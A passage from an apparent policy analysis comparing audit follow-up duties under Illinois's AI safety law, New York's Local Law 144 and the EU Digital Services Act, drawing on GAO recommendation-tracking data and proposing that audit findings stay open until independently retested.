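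The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures from the rules, and recommends improvements.

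Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law does not require the developer to do anything else in response to the findings, such as carry out the recommendations, explain why it rejects them or report on its progress. Officials must review the incident reports that developers send them, but they do not have to review audit reports, and the agency does not have to mention them in its annual summary.

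The attorney general can still use some findings in court. If an audit finds that a developer broke a specific promise in its published safety framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, and for up to $3 million for each later violation. The Illinois General Assembly set the same penalties for skipping the audit but none for ignoring a recommendation, so advice to strengthen weak controls may be unenforceable.

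Developers also write the frameworks that auditors hold them to. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised test, the developer can start running the test or remove the promise from its framework. If removing it is a material change, the developer must publish its reasons within 30 days. It could still be fined for the earlier breach, but the next auditor would no longer check for that test. The audit also covers the law's rules on frameworks but not those on incident reporting, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

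| Law | Who must reply to findings | Deadline for the reply | Who checks what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Nobody | None | City department, mostly after complaints |
| Digital Services Act | The company | One month | Next year's auditor, and the Commission if it chooses |
| SB 315 | Nobody | None; 30 days to publish the audit | Next year's auditor, and the attorney general if a finding suggests a violation |

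Illinois could adopt the European rule with little extra work. Developers already have to publish a summary within 30 days, and they could publish a reply to each recommendation at the same time. The agency could then keep a public list of the recommendations that developers have not fully carried out.

### How often do audited bodies follow advice?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has for decades recorded what happens to each of its recommendations. It can't force agencies to follow them, but Legis1 reports that by January 2026 agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier.

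GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) gives the same percentage for a different group, its 2,148 recommendations since 2011 on overlapping or wasteful programmes. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully carried out 1,538 and partly carried out 124. Of the more than 1,150 matters GAO has raised for Congress alone since 2000, GAO (2026) listed 277 as still open in April.

These figures don't show how much the tracking achieves, because agencies might have made many of the changes anyway. Auditors who know that someone will count the results may also prefer recommendations that are easy to carry out. Five years is a long wait for AI companies, which replace their models far more often. GAO also works for Congress, which controls agencies' budgets, while most AI auditors work for the company they examine.

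The list is still useful because it shows what remains undone. Legis1 could report that NASA had 46 open recommendations and had made no progress in a year on four that GAO considered a priority. New York's Comptroller follows up in a similar way. A review covered by City & State (2026) found that by April 2026 New York City had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the city's use of AI.

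### Do forced replies produce only paperwork?

The main objection to compulsory replies is that companies will improve their documents instead of their products. There is some evidence for this in Europe. The DSA Observatory found that in all 19 first-year audits, auditors largely limited their checks on large-scale risks to procedure, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A company can pass such checks with a better document. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of platforms' own yearly risk reports, which are separate from the audits, and found no meaningful change in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections.

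Leaving out the duty to reply doesn't avoid the problem, since an employer in New York can meet its audit duty by posting a table of numbers. It would be better to keep each finding open until someone outside the company has repeated the test. Suppose an auditor finds that a platform tells only 60% of people who flag illegal content what it decided. Six months later, the auditor could draw 400 new flags at random and close the finding only if at least 95% of the people who sent them had received an answer. A statement that the platform has updated its notification policy should not be enough. Yearly audits already do some of this retesting, which is how auditors found that so many platforms were still failing at these notices.

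Repeating the test works less well when a finding rests on judgement, such as whether a developer has underestimated the risk that its model could help someone build a weapon. A second expert may simply disagree with the first. A written reply is more useful in such cases because other experts can read the developer's reasons and challenge them, as long as the developer has not redacted the important parts.

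The checking also requires staff. If each of the 23 European audits covered 80 obligations, 21% of the opinions were not fully positive, and each of those opinions led to one recommendation, auditors would make nearly 390 recommendations a year. At 32 checks per investigator, the rate in the earlier staffing example, the Commission would need about 12 people, or three or four if it checked only the negative opinions. Illinois will have only a handful of developers to follow, so one or two people could probably check every reply.
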